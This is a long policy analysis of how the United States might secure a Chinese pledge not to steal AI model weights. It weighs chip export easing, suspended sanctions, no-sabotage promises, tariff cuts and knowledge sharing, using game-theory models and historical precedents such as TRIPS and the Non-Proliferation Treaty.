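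Safety exchanges could still make a pledge easier to reach and enforce, even though they can't compensate the trailing power for signing it. Ding's cases suggest that trust between technical experts takes years to build, and the two governments would need experts who trust each other to examine evidence of a suspected theft without revealing more secrets. The compensation would have to come mainly from access to recent models or from Washington lifting restrictions. The table compares the three offers, taking shared benefits to mean money.

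| | Access to hosted models | Shared benefits | Safety and security knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is it worth to the follower?** | A fair amount if the models are recent, but less where users already have proxies; little to armed forces | Potentially a lot, if the follower believes the promise | Little for general safety advice; more for security once its best models are closed |
| **What does it cost the leader?** | More distillation, partly offset by fees | The money itself, and heavy political opposition | Almost nothing for safety advice; possibly some intelligence for security advice |
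| **Does it speed the follower up?** | Yes, through distillation and faster research | Only slightly while chip controls remain | Slightly for general advice; more for shared techniques |
| **Can the leader withdraw it?** | Yes, within hours, though not what the follower has already learned | Yes, by stopping payments | It can stop the exchanges but not take back the knowledge |

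## Offering restraint on chips, sanctions and sabotage in return

In return for a pledge, Washington could also ease its limits on chip sales, stop threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions, or promise not to sabotage Chinese AI projects. These offers need no money from Congress, but each would weaken a tool that Washington uses to protect its lead.

### What China can buy now

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, began judging applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Chinese buyers may receive at most half as many chips as American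 buyers, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and Washington collects a 25% tariff as they pass through the United States.

Few chips reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in mid-July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Beijing let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most must stay outside mainland China. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200.

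On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion in sales, which would mean a price of $4,000 per chip, when an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sales, or they came by another route, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

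The day before Nvidia's announcement, BIS issued a rule restricting the main way around its chip limits. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes appeared to be lawful. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 rates nearly 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. The rule also abolished the Biden administration's export control on model weights, which the Trump administration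 had said it would not enforce, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

China's foreign ministry immediately objected, calling the rule "typical economic coercion" and saying it ran counter to understandings between the two countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, so his department would be well placed to offer changes to the rule in return for concessions in those talks.

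### What easing the limits would be worth

Washington would gain very little by letting China buy H200s, because Beijing has been turning them away to encourage its companies to use Chinese chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise, who says China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them. Beijing would probably value newer chips much more. The Trump administration never agreed to let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China, and the H200 is two generations behind the company's leading Rubin family, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At the November summit Trump spoke of selling Blackwells in two or three years, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports, but by then they would be old too.

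Beijing might be more interested in permission to rent chips abroad again or a promise of no new restrictions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". A standstill would require Washington to give up nothing it has today, but it would constrain officials who expect to close more loopholes.

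Easing the limits would shrink the American lead in computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at 74% and China's at 14%. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, and the two countries are otherwise equal, China does AI research at about 43% of the American speed. Doubling China's computing power would raise that to about 62%. China would gain much more from that doubling than from stealing a single model, because the extra speed would last as long as the chips.

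The United States would earn money from the sales, but perhaps not much. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If she is right, most chips sold to China would otherwise go to those customers.

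This concession will lose value as Chinese chips improve. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a prize-winning student essay published by China Focus, borrows three conditions for economic leverage from the political scientist William Norris: the target must need the trade more than the state that restricts it, must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere, and must be able to concede what the other side demands. The essay argues that chip controls failed all three and pushed China towards self-sufficiency. That goes too far for the best chips, which China still can't make in quantity. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, the Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang says the remaining bottleneck is the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. He also thinks the gap between the best American and Chinese models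 could last "for quite some time". But Chinese chips can already run many existing models, so the second condition is weakening, starting with less advanced chips.

### Why more chips make theft pay better

A stolen model is only as useful as the chips that run it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that a nation's power will depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. If the two multiply, then

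value of a stolen model = improvement over the follower's own model × computing power available to run it.

A follower with 50% more computing therefore gets 50% more out of the same theft. Under the narrow pledge, which allows distillation, the follower gives up theft worth 2.0 units a year. Suppose that Washington pays for the pledge by letting Chinese companies rent enough American chips to raise China's computing by half. A year of secret theft now brings the follower 3.0, or 2.7 after the cost of stealing, so the condition for keeping its word becomes

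9p(T − 0.8) ≥ 2.7, or T ≥ 0.8 + 0.3/p.

With a detection probability of 0.5, the follower needs a concession worth 1.4 a year, compared with 1.18 for a payment that has no effect on theft. Renting out finished models lowers the figure to 1.04.

This calculation assumes that the leader can cut off the chips when it detects a theft, which is possible with rented chips but not with chips it has already shipped. A follower that received all its chips in the first year could steal in the second, and the leader could punish it only by withholding future chip models. If Washington offers computing power at all, it should rent out capacity at data centres in countries it trusts, but the November rule now restricts such rentals.

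Having more chips makes some kinds of theft less valuable. A method for training a model with half the computing is worth most to a developer that is short of chips. Just Security describes distillation as one more adaptation to chip controls, after stockpiling, smuggling and offshore clusters. Easing the controls would therefore make China less interested in distillation and in methods that save computing, but more interested in stealing weights. That might help enforcement, since theft of weights is probably easier to detect, but a successful theft would do more damage.

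### Dropping the threat of sanctions

The United States openly threatened Chinese AI companies in July 2026. When Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, he also claimed it had bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used such systems in Thailand. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Bessent then warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Moonshot denied distilling and credited its own changes to the model's architecture, according to The Insider's *Китайские власти пообещали ответные меры на угрозы США наказать разработчиков Kimi K3*, a Russian-language report based on Reuters. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of AI "hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" against any step that seriously harmed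 Chinese interests.

A company on the Entity List has trouble getting American chips, software and cloud services. The threat of being listed matters less to a developer that already can't buy the best chips, but it still frightens foreign customers and investors, so dropping it could be worth something to Beijing. In the earlier example, distillation brings the follower 2.8 units a year. If sanctions would otherwise cut that by a quarter, a promise not to punish distillation would be worth 0.7, almost the 0.8 that the narrow pledge requires. The leader would keep losing customers to distilled models, though its companies could still block suspicious accounts.

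Beijing will make concessions to end the threat only if it expects Washington to carry it out, and Washington has often hesitated. In June a panel of US government agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). It got no promise about theft in return. By the autumn talks, Beijing had reason to think that Washington would hold back even without such a promise.

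The administration became tougher on 19 October, when it sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets related to Google's AI. It did so under a 2022 law that it had used only once before and never against China. A week later, China's commerce ministry published draft rules that would let it ban foreign companies from trading with or investing in China if they were accused of stealing Chinese trade secrets. Under the draft, the ministry could lift its measures if the accused company stopped and paid compensation. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes both events.

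The two governments will therefore soon have similar economic weapons, and a pledge could suspend their use. Suspending sanctions would be much safer for Washington than giving them up, since the power to reimpose them is one of its few ways to punish a breach. Just Security recommends a similar approach, in which Washington would raise the pressure in phases, from the Entity List to a freeze on the companies' assets. At each phase it would state what the companies must do to get relief, such as dismantling their networks of fake accounts.

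Sanctions also hurt the state that imposes them. China could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals, and Just Security notes that the United States has little ability to refine heavy rare earths itself. Blacklisted companies can also evade sanctions by setting up new subsidiaries, which some have done within weeks. As part of its trade truce with China, Washington had suspended a rule that covered subsidiaries. If theft continues despite the sanctions, the leader will be tempted to drop them, since they harm it every year without stopping the theft. This makes the threat of sanctions less believable from the start.

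### Trading sabotage for theft

Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that AI powers can deter each other by threatening sabotage. A state about to gain overwhelming power through AI would endanger its rivals' survival, as would a state that lost control of its AI. The rivals would therefore have good reason to disrupt the project first by secretly degrading a training run, launching a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none will dare to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

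Such a threat depends on spying, because a state can't sabotage a dangerous project in time unless it knows that the project exists and how far it has got. Hendrycks and colleagues include both espionage and sabotage in their deterrence plan, and list monitoring rivals' projects among its hard problems. They also propose openness about data centres and agreed escalation ladders, so that neither side mistakes a small disruption for the start of a war. Their discussion of protecting model weights is mainly about terrorists and other rogue actors, and much less about rival great powers.

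It is unclear how well the threat of sabotage would work. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran repaired the damage and went on enriching uranium. An AI developer could move a training run to another data centre, and a state that bombed a data centre would risk war. Nuclear retaliation deters because the attacked state can see at once what has happened and can still respond, but a secret effort to corrupt a training run might fail, pass for an ordinary fault, or come too late.

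A leader might still offer not to sabotage the follower's projects, but this alone is a modest concession because the leader has less reason to sabotage. The threat of sabotage is mainly valuable to the follower, which has more to fear from a rival's sudden dominance. A mutual ban on sabotage would therefore have the same flaw as a mutual ban on theft, since the follower would give up more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 2% chance of the leader gaining a decisive advantage that would harm the follower by 100 units, and that the follower's ability to sabotage halves this chance. The ability is then worth 1.0 a year to the follower. If American sabotage would harm the follower by 0.2 a year, a mutual ban leaves it 0.8 worse off. The concession it needs therefore doubles, from 0.8 for the narrow pledge alone to 1.6 for the pledge and the ban together. A one-sided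 American promise not to sabotage would instead be worth 0.2, a quarter of what the follower needs for the narrow pledge. The leader might offer more for a mutual ban, because its own data centres would be safer, but the extra would be in return for the ban and would not reduce the concession needed for the narrow pledge.

Theft and sabotage are both ways for a trailing state to avoid being left behind, so a state that has given up one will be more reluctant to give up the other. A trailing state that honours a no-theft pledge falls further behind, which makes the leader's sudden dominance more likely. If the pledge also banned spying on progress, the trailing state would have to guess how close the leader was to dominance, and might strike at a project that posed no danger. The exception for spying on progress is therefore even more important if either side relies on sabotage for its safety.

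A narrower promise would be more sensible. The two states could agree not to damage each other's data centres in peacetime, or never to attack the systems that keep a model under control, while leaving open what they would do if one of them came close to dominance. Both would keep sabotage as a last resort, but neither would gain much in return for giving up theft.

### What followed the 2015 understanding

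The United States has traded restraint on sanctions for a promise about theft once before. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of people and companies that profited from cyber theft of trade secrets. At the end of August, weeks before Xi's state visit, the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior security official, to Washington for talks. On 25 September the two presidents announced an understanding on commercial cyber theft, and Obama never imposed the sanctions.

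Intrusions did fall. *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye, counted 262 break-ins over about three years by 72 groups that FireEye believed to be based in China. Of these, 182 were in American organisations' networks. The number of break-ins had dropped by about 90% in two years, according to Reuters. But theft had not ended. FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the understanding, and another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts on seven American technology and drug companies within three weeks of it.

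The decline is weak evidence that the promise worked, because it began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye suggested several causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces, which had run many of the cruder operations, and cracking down on corruption, which probably stopped some officers hacking for private clients. Researchers had publicly exposed Chinese hacking groups, and in May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers. The threat of sanctions may have sped up a change that Xi already wanted.

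FireEye could also count only the break-ins it found. In the following years much of the hacking passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were generally better at hiding. Some of the drop may therefore reflect break-ins that FireEye missed. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still stealing trade secrets by cyber intrusion. American tariffs followed from July, and an update in November found that the theft had continued.

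The United States, the leader in this case, took about two and a half years to establish a breach and almost three to punish it. In the earlier example, even a two-year delay in discovery meant that the follower needed a larger concession than the leader would offer. In 2015 the United States gave up only a threat, and it lost nothing by withdrawing it. The concession was also made only once, so China had nothing more to gain each year by behaving well. A pledge that suspended sanctions one year at a time, with a review of the evidence before each renewal, would avoid that mistake.

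### Patents for market access

The TRIPS agreement of 1994 is a larger and more durable example of a technological leader making concessions in return for protection. It requires World Trade Organization members to meet minimum standards for patents, copyright and trade secrets, including patents that last at least 20 years. Poorer countries owned few patents and had often lawfully copied foreign medicines and other products, so they lost more than they gained from the new standards. A common explanation is that they signed because TRIPS came in a package with better access to rich countries' markets, above all for textiles and farm products.

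The economists Edwin Lai and Larry Qiu modelled this exchange in *The North's Intellectual Property Rights Standard for the South?* (2003). In their model, a rich North and a poorer South each choose how strongly to protect inventions. Stronger protection rewards inventors but raises prices for consumers, and each government considers only its own people's welfare. Most inventors live in the North, so the South chooses weaker protection. If the South adopts the Northern standard, the North gains more than the South loses, because more invention benefits consumers everywhere. The North can make up the South's loss by lowering its tariffs on the traditional goods the South exports, so that both gain.

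A no-theft pledge resembles this bargain, except that part of Lai and Qiu's surplus comes from extra invention, and it isn't clear that ending Chinese theft would make American companies invent much more. They already spend as fast as they can build data centres, and Glitz and Meyersson found no effect of East German theft on West German patenting. The rest of the surplus comes from removing tariffs, and that part applies better to a pledge. A tariff raises prices for the importing country's consumers and reduces the exporter's sales, so removing it can give the exporter more than the importer loses. A leader needs a concession like this when the follower gains more from theft than the leader loses.

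Developing countries later complained that they had made their concessions first and received little in return. Most of them had to have the new patent rules in place by 2000, while rich countries had ten years to remove their textile quotas and kept many of the most important ones until the last day, at the end of 2004. Farm tariffs and subsidies remained high. The World Bank estimated that TRIPS, once fully applied, would transfer more than $20 billion a year to the main technology-producing countries. During the AIDS crisis, patents on medicines became so contentious that in 2001 the WTO's members issued a declaration confirming that governments could override them to protect public health. Some critics deny that the exchange was voluntary, since the United States had been threatening countries with tariffs over their patent laws and had imposed them on Brazil in 1988.

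Beijing knows this history and would probably want American concessions early. Washington would prefer to make them as it sees results, so yearly instalments are again the natural compromise. TRIPS has lasted for three decades despite these grievances. Governments can read one another's patent laws and take a country that breaks the rules to a WTO panel, which can authorise trade retaliation. A similar panel could not look inside a ministry of state security to check whether it was keeping a no-theft pledge.

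### Whether a concession outside AI is easier

A tariff cut is easier to agree on than a concession in AI. It doesn't speed up the follower's research or make stolen weights more valuable, and it has supporters at home. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that a deal could help Trump in farming states after his party's losses in the midterm elections. The two governments have already agreed on a framework for $30 billion of tariff reductions. Washington could make some of those reductions conditional on a pledge, but it would have to do so before trading them for something else.

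Such a bargain is also more exposed to unrelated quarrels. A dispute over soybeans or Taiwan could end the tariff cut, and the pledge with it, even if nobody had stolen anything. If there is a 10% chance of this each year, both sides value the future less, and an honest follower needs 0.8 + 0.4/p instead of 0.8 + 0.19/p. The most the leader will concede falls from 1.96 to 1.74 a year. The table compares concessions the leader could offer for the narrow pledge. In every row except the last, the leader loses exactly as much from the concession as the follower gains.

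| How the leader pays | Follower's need at a detection probability of 0.5 | Lowest workable detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment that affects neither theft nor AI | 1.18 | 16% |
| Rented chips that raise computing by half | 1.40 | 26% |
| Tariff cut, with a 10% yearly risk of an unrelated breakdown | 1.60 | 42% |
| The same tariff cut, if it gives the follower 1.5 times what it costs the leader | 1.60 | 22% |

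The last row is more realistic for tariffs, because tariffs waste value on both sides. Trade concessions then do slightly better than rented chips even with a considerable risk of breakdown, though they would do worse if the risk were 20% a year.

The risk could well be that high. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Beijing's suspension of its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, days after Washington tightened its chip rules, and analysts were watching whether Beijing would retaliate by letting it lapse. The two governments could agree that only a proven theft would suspend the tariff cut, but both routinely use trade measures to retaliate in other disputes.

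## Why the leader's side of the bargain must last

Tariff cuts, chips and access to models can secure a lasting pledge only if both sides expect the concessions to continue. That expectation is built into the numerical example, because the leader reopens the same six-month gap and each side faces the same choice every year. In a real race the gap can widen or close, and one side may then have nothing to lose by breaking the deal.

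### How each side can lose its reason to continue

Once the leader has paid in full, the follower loses its reason to keep the pledge. Yearly instalments solve that problem, but the follower must then rely on the leader to keep paying. The leader pays because it fears what the follower will do if it stops, and a leader that has pulled far ahead may no longer be afraid. The follower can foresee this before it signs, and will then give little weight to the later instalments.

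*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar difficulty with the larger promise that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It describes a "power shift" problem, in which a cost large enough to bind a state today may not bind it after its power has grown. For instance, a sum of money that matters now might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. It also describes a "type shift" problem, in which the people in charge change, and so do their aims. A president can promise Beijing yearly tariff cuts, but his successor may not want to deliver them.

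A government can make a promise more credible by making it publicly, because breaking it would then hurt its reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough in the case they consider. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country gained by it, and other governments can punish the United States only if it still needs something from them later. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman go further. They think no realistic commitment between states can outweigh a threat to a state's survival. The stakes are much lower for a concession made in return for a no-theft pledge, so ordinary commitments might hold for a while. They would weaken if one side began to expect that AI would soon let it dominate the other.

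### A bargain that pays in knowledge

Instead of paying the follower, the leader could share some of its technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models such a deal between two states competing to develop AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully.

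Each state has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in units, and the leader has more. The game runs in periods, each with four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν, which adds one unit to its stock. Whether or not it succeeds, it also causes a failure with probability φ. A failure is an accident, a misuse or some other unintended harm, and it costs both states λ.
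3. If the most advanced state has made a discovery, there is a chance θ that it is the decisive one. Stafford and Trager call this "transformative AI". Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries away it is.
4. If it is not, the state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to give to the other.

Each unit of knowledge is worth α per period. A state that has a unit to itself gets all of that value, and two states that both have it get half each. The leader therefore loses α/2 in every later period for each unit it gives away, and the follower gains the same amount. The first state to reach the decisive technology receives τ in every later period, and the other loses κ. Both states discount the future by a factor δ.

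Without a deal, both states do research until one of them reaches the decisive technology, unless the follower falls so far behind that it gives up. Under the deal, the follower stops its research and the leader continues alone. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one unit of older knowledge, so the gap between them never changes. The leader keeps the decisive technology for itself. If the leader withholds a unit, or the follower does any research, the deal ends and both race from then on.

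Both states can gain from this arrangement. The leader no longer risks losing the race, and the follower receives a steady supply of knowledge without paying for research. Failures are also less common, because only the leader tries out new technology and it shares only what it has already tested.

### Why the gap can be too small or too large

Stafford and Trager work through an example in which δ is 0.95 and a state that does research has a 0.4 chance of a discovery. Each discovery by the most advanced state has a 0.1 chance of being the decisive one. Each state that does research causes both sides an expected loss of 0.25 a period from failures. A unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 a period, the winner gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. With these settings, both states keep the deal if the gap is two units. The follower breaks it at a gap of one, and the leader breaks it at three or more.

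The table gives each side's expected total over all future periods, calculated from the same settings and leaving out the knowledge each side already has. Totals are measured in units of one period's research cost. The leader's totals apply just after it has made a discovery, when it must decide whether to share.

| Gap | Follower keeps the deal | Follower races | Leader shares | Leader withholds |
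|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 |

The deal is worth the same to the follower at every gap, because the follower receives the same supply of knowledge. That value is slightly negative because the leader will eventually reach the decisive technology. Racing is worth more the closer the follower is to the leader. The follower would win about 35% of races from one unit behind, 24% from two and 17% from three. At a gap of one, the chance of winning is high enough that the follower refuses the deal.

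The leader's position is the reverse. Sharing a unit lowers its payoff by 0.45 a period, or 8.55 in present value, but lets it avoid a race. At a gap of one or two, the race is dangerous enough that the leader prefers to share. At a gap of three, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep the discovery to itself and let the follower race. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap has to be neither too small nor too large.

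In this example, the follower never drops out, however far behind it falls. A period's research lowers its payoff by 1.25, counting its own failures, but the knowledge it expects to gain adds 3.42 even if it has no hope of winning. With everything else unchanged, a follower far enough behind would give up research without a deal only if a unit of ordinary knowledge were worth less than about 0.33 a period. Between 0.33 and 0.50, the follower would keep racing if the leader didn't share, but the leader would share however large its lead, to avoid the follower's failures. Above 0.50, the leader stops sharing once it is far enough ahead.

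Higher stakes can make a deal easier because a leader shares only if it is afraid of losing. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty from 4 to 1, the follower accepts the deal at every gap, but the leader doesn't keep it at any. Even with the follower one unit behind, withholding is worth 27.9 to the leader and sharing is worth 26.8.

The useful result is qualitative, namely that a leader that is too comfortable has no reason to go on sharing. These numbers don't support recommending a particular lead for the United States, because nobody knows whether four to eight months corresponds to one, two or ten units, and Stafford and Trager set aside the question of how to measure a unit of research.

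### Why sharing can last where payment fails

Suppose instead that the leader pays the follower in cash to stop its research. The follower's knowledge stands still while the leader's grows, so the gap between them widens. The follower's chance of winning a race falls, and the leader becomes willing to pay less to avoid one. At some point the follower would be too far behind to bother racing, and the leader could stop paying. The follower can foresee this, so it does better to start racing shortly before that point, while it still has a chance. The leader, expecting this, has no reason to make the last few payments, so the deal breaks down a little earlier. The same argument applies to each earlier payment, back to the first, so the two never sign.

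Sharing avoids this because it keeps the gap constant. The follower is as able to resume the race in the tenth year as in the first, so the leader still has the same reason to keep its word. The follower accepts being permanently behind in return for keeping the means to enforce the deal.

Stafford and Trager find settings in which both kinds of deal work, and others in which only cash does. Cash deals unravel when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the decisive one is far away, because the follower can then predict fairly accurately when the payments will end. If discoveries are slow, the payments may last long enough that the follower accepts them.

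Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could also compensate the follower by letting it use a technology without learning how it works, for example through a programming interface. Hosted access to American models would do this. Such access resembles cash more than sharing, since a Chinese bank that rents Claude does nothing to keep Chinese developers within reach of American ones. The distillation that Washington worries about would make it more like sharing, because some leakage would keep the follower in the race and so give the leader a reason to keep compensating it.

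Sharing also carries a military risk that this model leaves out, because neither state in it can go to war. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2022), in *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion*, study a leader and a follower that divide their resources between production and arms, and find that the leader might refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology. AI is a highly general-purpose technology, and Washington would not share last year's training methods with Beijing based on a model in which those methods help only the economy.

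Some versions of the bargain would also give China little that is new. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date. With China six months behind, it has already matched most of the research that is more than six months old. China would benefit by no longer having to pay for that research, and Beijing has shown no wish to save money that way.

### When one side cannot see what the other is doing

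In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions, in each of which one side cannot monitor the other at all.

In the first, the follower can do research in secret while still collecting the leader's knowledge. It gets no benefit from its secret discoveries until it comes into the open, because making much use of them would give it away. It may also cause a failure, which would expose it at once. For some settings the follower gains by cheating, and the leader expects this and never agrees to share. The follower does better to stay honest, even though nobody is watching, when the decisive technology is probably many periods away or when failures are likely or damaging.

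In the second extension, the follower cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so it cannot check that the leader shares one unit per discovery. Instead, the leader hands over a unit at fixed intervals. Because discoveries are random, the gap between the two varies. If the leader goes a long time without a discovery, the follower may catch up completely, leaving the leader with nothing to hand over when the next unit is due. The follower cannot tell whether the leader has nothing to share or is breaking the agreement, so the deal collapses. The schedule can still work if discoveries are neither too frequent nor too rare, their benefits are moderate, and any one of them is unlikely to be decisive.

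These results depend on cheating being hard to profit from in secret. That is plausible for a leader that hides discoveries, since a company usually has to sell a product to make money from it. It is less plausible for a follower that steals, because a stolen model can help a laboratory or an intelligence service for months without anyone outside noticing. Even with these extensions, a no-theft pledge needs some real chance of detection.

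### What changes when the promise is only not to steal

Stafford and Trager leave theft out, so applying their results to a no-theft pledge requires inference. The most obvious difference is that their follower gives up the race, whereas a follower that signs a no-theft pledge keeps competing with its own research. The AI Futures Project goes further, recommending a "verified slowdown" in which both the United States and China would hold back, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

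Theft also improves the follower's alternative to any deal. Suppose that whichever state is behind can steal as well as do research, and that this raises its chance of gaining a unit of knowledge from 0.4 to 0.5 a period, with the other settings unchanged. From two units behind, racing is now worth 4.2 to the follower, up from −4.7, so it would refuse the deal it accepted before and keep refusing until the gap reached about nine units. The leader would now share at any gap, because a race against a thief is worth at most 19.7 to it, however far ahead it is. It could also offer more. At a gap of two, the deal leaves the leader 19.6 better off than the race would, and the follower would need only 6.6 more to accept.

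The next table uses the same invented rate of theft to compare the two promises at a gap of two, before the leader concedes anything.

| What the follower gives up | Follower's loss | Leader's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing only | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Stealing and its own research | 41.6 | 54.6 |

A follower that promises not to steal loses about a fifth as much as it would by dropping out of the race, but the leader gains less than a seventh as much as it would if the follower dropped out. The leader's gain is also smaller than the follower's loss, so no concession could satisfy both. In this model, a stolen unit simply moves value from one side to the other, and a follower that is close behind soon starts making discoveries of its own, which benefit both. A deal in which the follower drops out produces a surplus because one state stops paying for research and stops causing failures. The surplus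 from a no-theft pledge has to come either from what both sides save on guards and spies, as in the earlier numerical example, or from the extra value that the leader puts on its lead for security reasons.

Shared danger might make the pledge somewhat more valuable. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a companion draft, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. If theft is what lets it catch up, a pledge would delay this. China is a very capable follower, though, and the benefit would be hard to notice. Restraint also becomes easier to sustain as the common risk of disaster rises in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, but theft on its own creates much less common risk than a reckless race does.

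The leader's promise should be easier to believe in a no-theft bargain than in a bargain to stop racing. Cash payments for a halt to research break down because a follower that can only do research becomes less of a threat as it falls behind, which leaves the leader with less reason to keep paying. If the follower can steal, however, a wider gap gives it more to take, so the leader still has something to fear if it stops paying. Money or tariff cuts might therefore last in return for a no-theft pledge even where they would fail in return for a halt to research.

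That advantage disappears if the follower falls so far behind that it cannot use what it steals, as happened to the weakest East German industries. It also shrinks as the leader's security improves, because the leader then loses less by walking away. A follower that signs while American laboratories are easy to break into should expect the United States to want new terms once they are harder to break into. The advantage also ends if the leader develops a technology that decides the contest.

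A concession that is right at signing can also become too small. Gan shows this for an agreement to pause AI development. Both sides' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a state that secretly restarts research would reach the frozen frontier sooner. In his illustrative example, two years of pause cut the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 5.74. The other side then has less time to respond, which makes deterring a breach more expensive, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. A no-theft pledge does not freeze the frontier, but a follower with more chips gets more out of any model it steals, so a fixed concession would also stop being enough to deter theft. A pledge that expired after a year or two would let both sides reset the terms before either had a reason to break them.

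### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty traded

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, is the best-known bargain of this kind. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return the states that had them agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology and pursue disarmament. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes access to the technology as conditional on accepting the IAEA's safeguards, which are inspections and accounting rules meant to show that nobody is diverting material to weapons.

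The original plan did not include sharing. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many other countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. The superpowers particularly wanted to win over several of these countries, which American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade. From the second half of 1967, the two superpowers revised the text. Article III now requires that inspections not hamper peaceful nuclear development, and Article IV commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

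Stafford and Trager see their Goldilocks effect in this history. The nuclear powers made concessions because some countries were close to a bomb, and most of the others signed because they were not too close. India, Israel and Pakistan also fit the pattern, since they never joined and all three built nuclear weapons. But the historian Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite as a critic, denies that the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint. He argues that the United States did not consider itself committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb, and points out that it shared nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty.

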